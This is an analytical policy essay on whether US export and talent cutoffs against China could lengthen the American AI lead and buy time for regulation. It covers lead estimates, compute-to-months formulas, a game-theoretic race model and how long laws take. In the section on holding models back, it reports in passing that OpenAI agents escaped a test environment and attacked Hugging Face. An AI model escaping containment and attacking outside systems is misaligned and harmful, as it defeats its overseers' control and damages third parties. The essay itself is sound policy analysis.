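Zegart and Johnston also conclude that America trains Chinese researchers and then fails to keep them. Their data can't show this, because they looked only at people who had worked on a Chinese company's papers, which excludes anyone who left Tsinghua for Google and stayed there. The Carnegie study started with researchers in America and followed them wherever they went, so it is much better evidence on how many leave America.

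The two studies are compatible. Most leading Chinese researchers who settled in America stayed there, and DeepSeek still found enough good people in China to build its models. Cutting Chinese researchers off from American training would probably slow a company like DeepSeek less than cutting off its chips.

### A chip stays in America, but a researcher may not

The main objection to including people in a cutoff is that it can reduce America's talent and add to China's. A researcher whom the United States turns away keeps her skills and may take them to a Chinese company, whereas a chip that China can't buy usually goes to an American one.

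Losing foreign researchers would especially hurt a plan to buy time, because the alignment work meant for that time needs researchers too. If visa rules drive some of them away, America will get less done in whatever time it has. Simon (2026) argues in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* that, more generally, openness to foreign talent has been the American system's main advantage.

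Supporters of restrictions reply that people who return to China take valuable knowledge with them. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten in the Carnegie sample who left for China, is a good example. He studied at Tsinghua, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and co-wrote influential papers with leading American researchers, then returned to China, where he founded Moonshot in 2023. The Washington Times (2025) describes a survey of other Chinese AI leaders with American experience, including Wang Zhongyuan, the head of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, who had worked for Facebook and Microsoft Research Asia. But Microsoft Research Asia is in Beijing, so its Chinese staff can learn from an American company without a visa.

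These careers show that people take knowledge with them when they move, but not how much of their success came from America. Yang was a gifted graduate of China's best technical university before he left. If the United States had refused him a visa, he might well have founded an AI company in China sooner, with less training and fewer contacts.

Li, a researcher at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, writes in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) that when careers stop crossing borders, "what stops moving is the tacit layer", meaning skills that are hard to learn except by working with other people. An engineer who has spent three years on training runs at Anthropic has far more of these skills than a new doctoral student. The case for restrictions is therefore strongest for staff at the leading companies, but visa limits fall mainly on students.

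Theft by employees is also a risk. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that Humans First, which campaigns for democratic oversight of AI, cites foreign employees at AI companies as a security concern. It is one of the few groups that want both more regulation and closer scrutiny of foreign staff. The same report describes the October arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room. A rule aimed at Chinese nationals would not have covered him.

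Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue for continuing to recruit abroad while vetting staff according to the risk they pose. Vetting would address the most serious worry, access to secrets, without sending away people who never had that access. It wouldn't stop an honest employee from going home with what she had learned.

### One graduate under open and closed rules

Suppose a Tsinghua graduate has just finished a doctorate at an American university, where she worked on training models to write software. Google and Moonshot both offer her a job. She can get an American work visa only under open rules.

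The Carnegie figures give a rough idea of what would happen to 100 people like her. Under open rules, 87 would stay in the United States, 10 would go to China and 3 would go elsewhere. Under closed rules, all 100 would have to leave. If they split between China and other countries in the same proportion as those who left in the Carnegie sample, about 77 would end up in China.

| | United States | China | Elsewhere |
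|---|---|---|---|
| Open rules | 87 | 10 | 3 |
| Closed rules | 0 | 77 | 23 |

Under the closed rules, America loses 87 researchers after paying for much of their training. China gains 67, but they arrive without years of experience at companies like Google. The closed rules leave China worse off only if each of the 10 researchers who would otherwise have returned with that experience is worth nearly eight new graduates. That is conceivable for a founder like Yang but hard to believe of the average returnee, and even then America would still have lost the 87.

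The result depends heavily on how many people would have stayed. If Chinese companies became so attractive that only half stayed, about 38 would go to China even under open rules, and each would need to be worth only about two new graduates. Washington would therefore learn more from the stay rates of people graduating now than from the 2019 sample.

If the United States refused a student visa to a Chinese AI student, China would lose the benefit of her American doctorate, and American universities would lose her research. She would probably study at Tsinghua or Peking University instead and then apply to a company like DeepSeek, where more than half the researchers whose careers are known seem to have taken a similar path.

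## How many months a cutoff buys and how many a slowdown spends

Analysts can roughly estimate how many months a cutoff adds to the American lead and how many a slowdown takes away.

### How long the lead is

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models between three and nine months behind the best American ones. The longest series comes from Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score and calculates how long ago the best American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. Up to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months.

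The gap grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, and has been as short as four months. When the data ended in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April, so the gap was about eight months. An estimate made the week after a big Chinese release will show a much smaller gap than one made the week before.

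In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind American models (CAISI 2026). CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the test results, a method borrowed from school exams. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek's model on CAISI's scale, which means its odds of solving any given task were about 12 times as high. If DeepSeek's model solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

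In DeepSeek's own tests, the same model matched American models that were only two months old. The choice of tests explains the difference. On a public set of hard science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On CAISI's private test of translating software between programming languages, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private ones are probably a better guide.

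A small gap in scores can also mean a long gap in time. The state-run Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the best American and Chinese models are only 2.7% apart in performance. But DeepSeek V4 scored only six percentage points below GPT-5.5 on the public science questions in an evaluation that put it eight months behind overall.

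Several estimates suggest that the gap narrowed in the first half of 2026. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI compared open models with closed ones rather than China with the US, but most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

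Then, in July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the release as resetting the race overnight. But Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that a joint assessment by the American and British governments had put K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities. The two results can both be true because they measure different skills. For a plan to buy time, the cyber gap matters more than the front-end coding result.

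By the autumn the gap may have been growing again. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI comparison that put Z.ai's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests, without explaining the estimate, that the crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

All these figures are backward-looking. The Substack writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes the backward-looking gap (how long ago America had what China has now) from the forward-looking gap (how long China will need to reach what America has now). The two are equal only if Chinese developers make the same progress as fast as American developers did. A plan to gain time depends on the forward-looking gap. A cutoff lengthens that gap as soon as it slows work in China, but the usual measurements won't show the change until a Chinese model comes out late or performs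 worse than expected.

Few people publish forecasts of the gap between US and Chinese models. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* mentions one from Jie Tang, a cofounder of Z.ai, who said in June that China would have a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos before the end of the year. Anthropic gave its first partners access to Mythos Preview in April, so he was predicting a gap of about eight months at most.

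Dating models by their public release probably understates the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often withhold their most capable models for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk's December article on how an American slowdown would affect Chinese AI adds two months to account for this, which brings its estimate of the gap to about nine months. The two-month figure is the writer's personal estimate.

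### From chips to months

Estimating how much a cutoff would add to the US lead requires converting chips into months. The Institute for Progress, whose work ChinaTalk calls the best on the question so far, estimates that a 16-fold compute advantage should give a lead of about 13 months. That ratio already counts the compute that Chinese laboratories rent abroad. The Institute then subtracts about 6.5 months for distillation, which leaves 6.5 months, close to the gap that Epoch AI measures.

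According to 80,000 Hours, distillation is worth as much to Chinese companies as having four times as many chips. That is two doublings for 6.5 months, or 3.25 months each. As a formula:

lead from compute alone = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio) months

The table applies the formula to other ratios. The last column subtracts 6.5 months for distillation each time.

| American compute for each unit of Chinese compute | Lead from compute alone (months) | Lead after distillation (months) |
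|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 9.8 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 10.3 | 3.8 |
| 16 | 13 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 14.9 | 8.4 |
| 48 | 18.2 | 11.7 |

Subtracting 6.5 months for distillation in every case is crude. Copying can bring a follower level with the leader but not past it, so distillation must recover fewer months when the gap is small. If distillation always recovered half the lead, a ratio of 9 to 1 would leave a lead of about five months rather than four.

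The 9 to 1 row matters because the research group Forethought uses that ratio. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, compares all the AI compute in the two countries, because he cares about how much AI each could run in its economy and armed forces as well as in research. The Institute for Progress compares only the top laboratories. Parrack also gives a third ratio, about 3.5 to 1, for one leading American laboratory and one Chinese counterpart, which is consistent with 16 to 1 only if America has four or five times as many laboratories of that size. A ratio between laboratories is probably more useful than a national one for predicting how good the best models will be, since national totals include chips used for other purposes, such as recommending videos.

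Other writers convert compute into time differently. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, while the Institute's formula gives 11 months. The AI Futures Project once estimated that a fivefold advantage might mean only three to six months, while the formula gives seven and a half. The Institute's conversion could be off by a factor of two in either direction.

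The 6.5 months for distillation are also uncertain. The Institute based that figure partly on DeepSeek's experiments with its own R1 model. In one, according to Hindustan Times, a small model trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. But DeepSeek had full access to the stronger model. A company that distills Claude through fake accounts can't see its hidden reasoning and risks losing the accounts. It also wants to catch up at the frontier, where good training examples are harder to get. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington similarly estimated that the gap could almost double without distillation.

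ChinaTalk thinks that fast following as a whole is worth more than 6.5 months. American labs pay high prices for the newest training data and reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks that models learn from. Months later, the sellers often offer the same material more widely and far more cheaply, so a company that can wait can spend the savings elsewhere. Counting such advantages, ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without American work to follow.

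Chinese developers have produced some famous improvements in efficiency. They may be better at getting results from few chips, in which case less of their progress depends on America. But Epoch AI thinks laboratories with a lot of compute probably find new methods faster than those with little. A laboratory with more chips can try more ideas and can also adopt the methods that Chinese developers publish.

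### What a cutoff adds

ChinaTalk has estimated the effect of one part of the cutoff, the November rule on renting chips abroad, in months of compute delay. With a three-month delay, Chinese companies would get in June the compute they would otherwise have had in March. ChinaTalk's model includes only clusters of more than 2,000 chips.

By the end of 2028, the rule delays China by a bit more than a month for every 10% of rented compute it stops. At that rate, ChinaTalk's headline gain of six months requires stopping a little over half of the rented compute. If officials stopped only a fifth, the gain would be a little over two months.

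Those are months of compute, and ChinaTalk warns that the gap in capability is likely to be narrower because of fast following. If Chinese compute would otherwise nearly double in a year, as the Institute for Progress expected, a six-month delay leaves China with about 72% of the compute it would have had. By the formula, that adds roughly a month and a half to the capability lead. Even if the rule removed all the rented compute that China can use for frontier training, about a third of its total, the ratio would rise from 16 to 24 and the lead would grow by just under two months. Companies that depend heavily on chips abroad, such as Moonshot, could fall further behind than this average.

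A complete cutoff would do far more. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute to come from American chips by the end of 2027. If China lost all of that, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would triple to 48 to 1, and compute alone would give America a lead of about 18 months. If distillation stopped as well, America would keep that whole lead. Eighteen months is the midpoint of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies might lock in.

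But nobody can take back the chips already in China. The ratio would approach 48 to 1 only as those chips wore out, and only if smuggling stopped and Chinese factories didn't catch up in the meantime. The top of Anthropic's range, a 24-month lead, looks even harder to reach because it would require a ratio of about 170 to 1.

On these figures, ending distillation completely would add about six months to the US lead, while the remote-access rule on rented chips might add one or two.

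### How fast a slowdown uses up the lead

Slowing AI development uses up the US lead over China, but some regulation uses up almost none of it. Astral Codex Ten says typical American safety proposals ask large developers to publish the rules their models follow, have a safety policy, leave whistleblowers alone, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if they could. It calls these "relatively cheap asks". The US would hardly need a cutoff to keep its lead under such a law.

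The simplest way to calculate how long a lead lasts is to assume that China makes one month's worth of progress every month, and that the United States slows to a fraction v of China's speed. The lead starts at L months. After t months China has advanced by t and America by only vt, so the lead has shrunk to L − (1 − v)t. It reaches zero when

t = L / (1 − v)

If America starts seven months ahead and moves at half China's speed, its lead lasts 7 / 0.5 = 14 months. If a cutoff first adds six months, the lead lasts 13 / 0.5 = 26 months. Adding only the month and a half from the remote-access rule makes it last 8.5 / 0.5 = 17 months.

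These numbers are illustrative, but one result holds for any v. If America would otherwise have kept pace with China, then when its lead of L months runs out, it will be exactly L months behind where it would have been. A sharper slowdown uses up the lead sooner, but the total delay is the same. That is why Amodei expects the lead to limit pacing. The extra year or two he wants for alignment would therefore take a lead of 12 to 24 months, unless China slowed down too. A seven-month lead is too short, and a 13-month lead would barely cover the lower figure.

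Few politicians would be happy to end up level with China. A government that insisted on staying four months ahead could use only three months of a seven-month lead, enough for six months at half speed. If a cutoff extended the lead to 13 months, the government could use nine, enough for 18 months. The cutoff would triple the time available to that government, but less than double it for one that would accept a tie. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead was far enough, and none had a clear answer.

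The formula leaves out a good deal:

- Nobody knows L exactly, and it differs from one skill to another.
- A cutoff takes effect gradually, whereas the formula adds all its months on the first day.
- Both countries' speeds stay constant, so AI never accelerates AI research, and America never speeds up again when China gets close.
- China continues at full speed whatever America does.

The last of these assumptions is probably wrong. Hindustan Times compares Chinese developers to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. When the boat slows down, so does the skier. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems to share this view. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that he banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because a company that copies Claude can keep catching up to it but will struggle to surpass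 it.

Suppose half of China's progress comes from following America. If America slows to half speed, China slows to three-quarters speed. The lead shrinks by only a quarter of a month each month, so a seven-month lead lasts 28 months without a cutoff. That is slightly longer than the 26 months it lasts with a cutoff if China's progress doesn't depend on America's.

The half is a guess, but if Chinese developers can no longer learn from American models, an American slowdown no longer slows them down. Supporters of a cutoff can therefore count the six months from distillation as extra lead or as a delay that an American slowdown would impose on China, but not as both. Chip controls don't have this problem, because a shortage of chips slows Chinese developers whether or not American developers slow down.

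### Limiting what companies can use

ChinaTalk considers two ways for America to slow down. In one, the government limits what goes into development, for example by capping companies' compute or restricting their use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to use up a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

If the American laboratories gave up half their compute, the ratio would fall from 16 to 8, and the lead from compute alone would shrink by about three months, from 13 to just under ten. If they gave up three-quarters, the ratio would fall to 4 and the lead to 6.5 months, which distillation could wipe out.

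A cutoff can directly offset a cap on American compute, because this calculation depends only on the ratio of American to Chinese compute. If China lost a third of its compute, the American laboratories could give up a third of theirs and stay as far ahead. If the remote-access rule worked perfectly, China would lose roughly a third of the compute it uses for frontier models. If the rule stopped only half of that, it would offset a cap that cut American compute by about a sixth.

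It is harder to estimate how many months a limit on automated research would take. Such a limit leaves the number of chips unchanged and restricts what companies do with them, so the conversion from chips to months doesn't apply. If AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, the limit could delay companies far longer than a modest cap on compute would.

### Holding models back

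In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American companies keep developing at full speed but hold each new model back for longer to test it. ChinaTalk doesn't call this pacing, because capabilities inside the companies grow as fast as before. It covers the scenario because American regulation seems to be moving toward it.

If companies hold every new model back for an extra six months, the effect depends on how much Chinese developers need the released models. The table shows the two extremes, starting from a public gap of seven months and a true gap, which includes unreleased models, that ChinaTalk estimates at nine months.

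| | Public gap (months) | True gap (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the delay | 7 | 9 |
| After it, if China is unaffected | 1 | 9 |
| After it, if China depends entirely on released models | 7 | 15 |

If China is unaffected, its models keep coming out on the old schedule while American ones come out six months later. To the public, China seems to have almost caught up, though the best American models are as far ahead as ever. If China depends entirely on released models, its own progress slips by six months too. The public still sees the usual seven-month gap, while the American companies' unreleased models move six months further ahead of China's.

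ChinaTalk argues that delaying releases would probably preserve the true gap between American and Chinese developers and might widen it. If fast following saves China about six months, then six months without new American models to learn from would set it back about as far as the delay sets back American companies' public models. But Chinese developers also learn from blog posts about promising techniques, training data they buy once it gets cheaper, and gossip from San Francisco. Those sources would remain during a delay, so the delay would probably slow China by somewhere between zero and six months.

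American companies would lose some revenue while they held back their best models. ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors. That seems right if the public gap stays near seven months, but much less so if it shrinks to one month.

Delaying a model's release doesn't make the model safe before then, even if the delay preserves the lead. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment, and a later release date would not have stopped them. Spies would also have six more months to steal each model before its release. A delay gives testers more time to find problems that would affect the public, but dangerous capabilities would still exist just as soon.

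### Forethought's case that pacing is affordable

Parrack also concludes that America can slow down without unacceptable harm to its national security. He considers only that question and takes the safety benefits as given. He suggests, for example, capping the compute companies use for frontier research while they continue to deploy AI widely. In his view, America's lead of several years in compute matters more than its lead of a few months in model quality.

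More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments at once and use more AI systems as researchers. But some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so research speed rises more slowly than compute. Parrack estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times as much compute does research about 1.9 times as fast. Since 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, his estimate implies that doubling research speed takes about four times the compute.

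A leading American laboratory could then match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with less than a third of its own compute, and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it instead put twice as much compute into research as its counterpart, it would move about 1.4 times as fast and still have more than 40% of its compute left.

If Parrack is right, a slowdown uses up the lead far more slowly than the simple formula suggests. A lab that works 1.9 times as fast as its rival and then halves its speed still works at 95% of the rival's speed, so a seven-month lead would last 140 months.

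The American lead has mostly stayed around seven months, though it should have grown steadily if American research is nearly twice as fast. The lead has probably held steady because Chinese developers are behind and can copy discoveries, which takes less compute than making them. Parrack's estimate of 1.9 applies to two laboratories at equal capability, each making its own discoveries, so it is a better guide to what would happen if China caught up and had nobody left to copy than to the next year or two.

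Parrack adds that pacing may slow development only a little. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these setbacks. The time saved could offset a mild slowdown, but hardly a year's delay.

He also wants to use the time to protect American laboratories from spies. He has good reason to make this a high priority, because a theft of model weights could erase months of lead that a cutoff had taken years to build.

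Finally, Parrack argues that America would be in a strong position even if Chinese models became just as good. With nine times the compute, it could run about nine times as many AI workers, including several defenders for every Chinese attacker. If China put half its compute into research and America matched that amount once, America would have 17 times as much compute left for running AI as China. If four American companies each matched it, the ratio would still be 14 to 1. These ratios are less reassuring if American models fall behind, because many copies of a weaker model may all miss a flaw in a power grid's software that a stronger one finds.

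### How the American lead could still disappear

One objection Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while America can't. A Chinese project that combined four laboratories of the size in his comparison would have slightly more compute than one leading American laboratory, but by his estimate it would do research only about 7% faster. Its members would also have to take chips from their paying customers. Hindustan Times reports that each of America's tech giants has a larger supply of advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined, in which case even a complete Chinese pool would be smaller than one American company's supply.

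He also asks what happens if America slows down and export controls then fail. If American laboratories have given up half their compute, and China's doubles because Washington approves large sales or stops policing rentals, the ratio of American to Chinese compute falls from 16 to 4. Compute alone then gives America a 6.5-month lead, all of which China can erase through distillation.

China's compute would double only if the cutoff failed on a very large scale. The 1.12 million chips that ByteDance and Alibaba asked to install in Southeast Asia would have added about a quarter to the Chinese total, shortening the US lead by roughly one month. But the US government changed its policy on chip sales three times in 2025, and a cap on American companies could take longer to repeal than an export rule, leaving them restricted after sales to China resumed. A cap that loosened automatically when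 Chinese compute rose would reduce that risk.

Parrack's remaining objection is that America might accidentally lose its lead and fall behind China. That would matter most if AI systems began to improve themselves, with each generation speeding up work on the next. Suppose that research triples in speed once a laboratory's AI can do most of it, and that a slowed-down America reaches that point one month after China. In that month, China makes progress that would take three months at today's speed. If each further improvement raises the speed again, the gap in progress keeps growing, even though America still reaches each stage only a month after China.

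AI that can improve itself would make a small American lead more valuable. That gives people worried about China a reason to resist a slowdown when people worried about safety most want one. The margin a government needs also depends on how close self-improvement is, so four months might be ample one year and dangerously small the next.

Parrack answers that compute becomes more useful as AI does more of the research, because each additional chip can run more AI researchers. America would then have an advantage in catching up as well as in staying ahead. But it would still have to notice that it had fallen behind, and a Chinese laboratory might not release a self-improving model for anyone to test.

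## Whether the time would be used for oversight

The plan to buy time works only if fear of China is a main reason the United States doesn't regulate AI and a government that felt safer would use the extra months for oversight.

### What blocks regulation

President Trump has cited the risk that China will catch up as a reason to keep AI rules light, according to InfoCom. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that when Amodei called for pacing in September, Trump turned him down on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

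A president who thinks this way might relax if America were two years ahead, or he might decide that nobody should slow down until the race is won, however far behind China is. His other objections, that the danger is a hoax and that strong rules would bankrupt the industry, don't depend on the size of the lead.

David Sacks gave mixed reasons too. He warned that every month of the lead counted, but in October 2025 he also accused Anthropic of scaring people into rules that would hurt start-ups, a complaint that does not depend on competition with China.

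Technology companies have a more practical objection: each state writes its own rules. They have lobbied Congress to override state laws with a single federal standard, which is known as preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate in Congress's Hands* (2026). Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think-tank, argued that a patchwork of state laws could damage America's competitiveness, so competition with China is part of this debate too. But a longer lead over China would not reduce companies' costs of complying with several sets of rules.

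Preemption also divides politicians who might otherwise agree on safety, because they disagree about who should regulate AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that Democrats, some of Trump's supporters, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed the order.

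Congress is also usually slow to pass legislation. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. A single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees, so they split the draft into 11 bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved its share of the bills in July, but none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

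Many politicians also doubted the danger. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalled that a few years earlier, most policymakers saw AI as something like the latest consumer app. He admitted that even people who wanted to act found it hard to design good rules for harms that hadn't happened yet.

The best test so far of the argument that competition with China is a reason not to regulate AI is the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The ban's supporters warned about China, but the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. The vote shows that the argument could fail badly when the best Chinese models were only months behind, though it doesn't show that senators wanted federal regulation. California and New York passed safety laws later that year without waiting for a longer lead over China.

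The November 2026 elections may matter more for regulation than any extra months a cutoff would buy. An NBC exit poll found that AI and data centers weighed heavily in the choices of more than half of voters. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, so the opinions of Trump and a few dozen Republicans still matter a lot. If some of those Republicans sincerely worry about China, a cutoff could win their votes for regulation. The premise that fear of China is what stands in the way of regulation is probably most realistic in this much narrower form.

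### What modest rules cost

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in late 2025 that the safety rules then under discussion cost too little to affect the race with China. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test AI models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million. A large company might spend $25 million to do the same work itself. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most 0.1% to the training cost.

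People at AI laboratories told Alexander that staff time, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1% of training costs as an estimate. He added another 1% for the next round of likely demands, such as outside audits. If America could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's best, the combined 2% would reduce that to about 9.8 times. That shortens the lead by about three days, using the Institute for Progress' conversion from compute to months.

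Selling chips to China would shorten the US lead far more than a testing law would. Alexander cites the Institute's projection that allowing direct sales of advanced chips would cut America's advantage over China in newly added compute from 10–30 times to about two times. By the same conversion, a fall from ten times to two equals seven and a half months. Sacks opposed a testing law because of China but favoured the chip sales, a position that gets the relative size of the two effects backwards.

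Alexander also thinks safety rules might help America in the AI race. California's law makes large developers disclose how they protect unreleased models, which could make the models harder to steal. A small rule now could also prevent a disaster that would frighten Congress into passing a much harsher one. He is more worried about laws like Colorado's, which requires schools, hospitals and businesses to check every year whether the AI they use discriminates. Such laws slow the adoption of AI, and he thinks adoption is where China is strongest.

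His estimate seems right for the laws he was discussing, but it covers only the monetary cost, and some proposals from late 2026 would also make companies wait. He acknowledges that stronger rules could one day slow American AI substantially. The fear of China is therefore mostly mistaken for transparency and testing rules, and the United States doesn't need a cutoff to adopt them. Buying time would make sense only for stricter rules.

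### Whether a longer lead makes the leader more careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a standard mathematical model of the idea that the leader in a race takes more care when it is further ahead.

In the model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

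A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by *D*. The leader picks *s*, and the follower can respond in two ways:

- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI is safe with probability *s*, so this is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower.
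- It can overtake by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *D*. It then wins, and its AI is safe with a probability of almost *s* − *D*, so this is worth almost *s* − *D*.

Overtaking pays if *s* − *D* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader can therefore raise its safety level to *D*/*e* before the follower finds it worthwhile to cut corners and win. It has no reason to stop lower, because it wins anyway and would only be making its own AI more dangerous. So the leader chooses

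*s* = *D*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

| Lead *D* | Enmity *e* | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 55% |

With a lead (*D*) of 0.3, halving the enmity (*e*) doubles the leader's safety level, as would doubling the lead. This partly supports the case for a cutoff, since a larger lead makes the leader more careful if nothing else changes. But a cutoff is a hostile act and may raise enmity too. In the third row, both are 50% higher than in the second, and the chance of disaster is the same. In the fourth, enmity has risen faster than the lead, and everyone is in more danger than before despite the larger lead.

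The paper gives every team the same *e*, but the derivation uses only the follower's. The leader is limited by how far the follower would go to avoid losing. For this plan, the follower's *e* is how much Beijing minds an American victory, which depends partly on whether the two governments are still talking.

The model's numbers don't convert into months, and nobody can measure enmity on a scale from 0 to 1. A bigger problem is that the leader in the model is one team that automatically spends its lead on safety, whereas the United States has several companies racing each other. Amodei writes that they are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If each company is a team, the leader's *D* is its distance from the next American company, and pushing Moonshot or DeepSeek back by a year doesn't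 change that distance. The lead over China would become the relevant one only if a rule bound all the American companies.

### Anthropic's condition for pausing

Anthropic has written the idea into its own policy. It used to promise that it would pause development if it couldn't make its models adequately safe. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

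Supporters of a cutoff can point to a company that takes the dangers of AI unusually seriously but concluded that it could risk stopping only when it was well ahead. A government is likely to think the same. If so, a bigger lead makes a pause possible when good intentions are not enough.

On a less charitable reading, the old promise had value because it didn't depend on the size of Anthropic's lead. Anthropic now judges for itself whether its lead is significant, and a company under commercial pressure can always decide that it isn't. Washington could do the same. The people Qian asked there couldn't say how large a lead would be enough, and without a target the government can keep seeking a larger one.

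Anthropic's behaviour since then fits neither reading perfectly. In November it delayed its next model by at least six weeks even though its American rivals were close behind. It also held back the general release of some new models until it could detect misuse better, and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Smaller-scale research continues during the delay (Business Today, *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*). So a company can take a short delay without a large lead. Investors didn't seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day it announced the delay (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

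The policy and the delay together suggest that a lead matters more for long pauses than for short ones. But they are weak evidence about what a longer lead over China would do, because the rivals involved are mostly American.

### How long laws take

The months a cutoff might add look small beside the time that legislatures take.

| Law | Proposed | Signed or adopted | Main duties apply | Months from proposal to duties |
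|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | April 2021 | mid-2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 80 and 88 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |

The European dates are for AI systems used in sensitive areas. The duties for uses such as hiring were due in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices in August 2027, but the EU postponed both in July 2026. Its rules for general-purpose models like Claude took effect sooner, in August 2025, but that was still more than four years after the proposal.

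SB 53 looks quick partly because California had already debated a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. Counting from that bill, California took almost two years to get a law that mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The RAISE Act is similar. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass in early 2026.

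The time Congress spends debating a law doesn't use up the US lead over China, because American companies carry on at full speed in the meantime. But the debate doesn't delay dangerous capabilities either. If Amodei was right in September that a dangerous swarm of agents could be 6 to 12 months away, and Congress takes two years, the swarm could arrive before the law does, regardless of whether China is seven or seventeen months behind.

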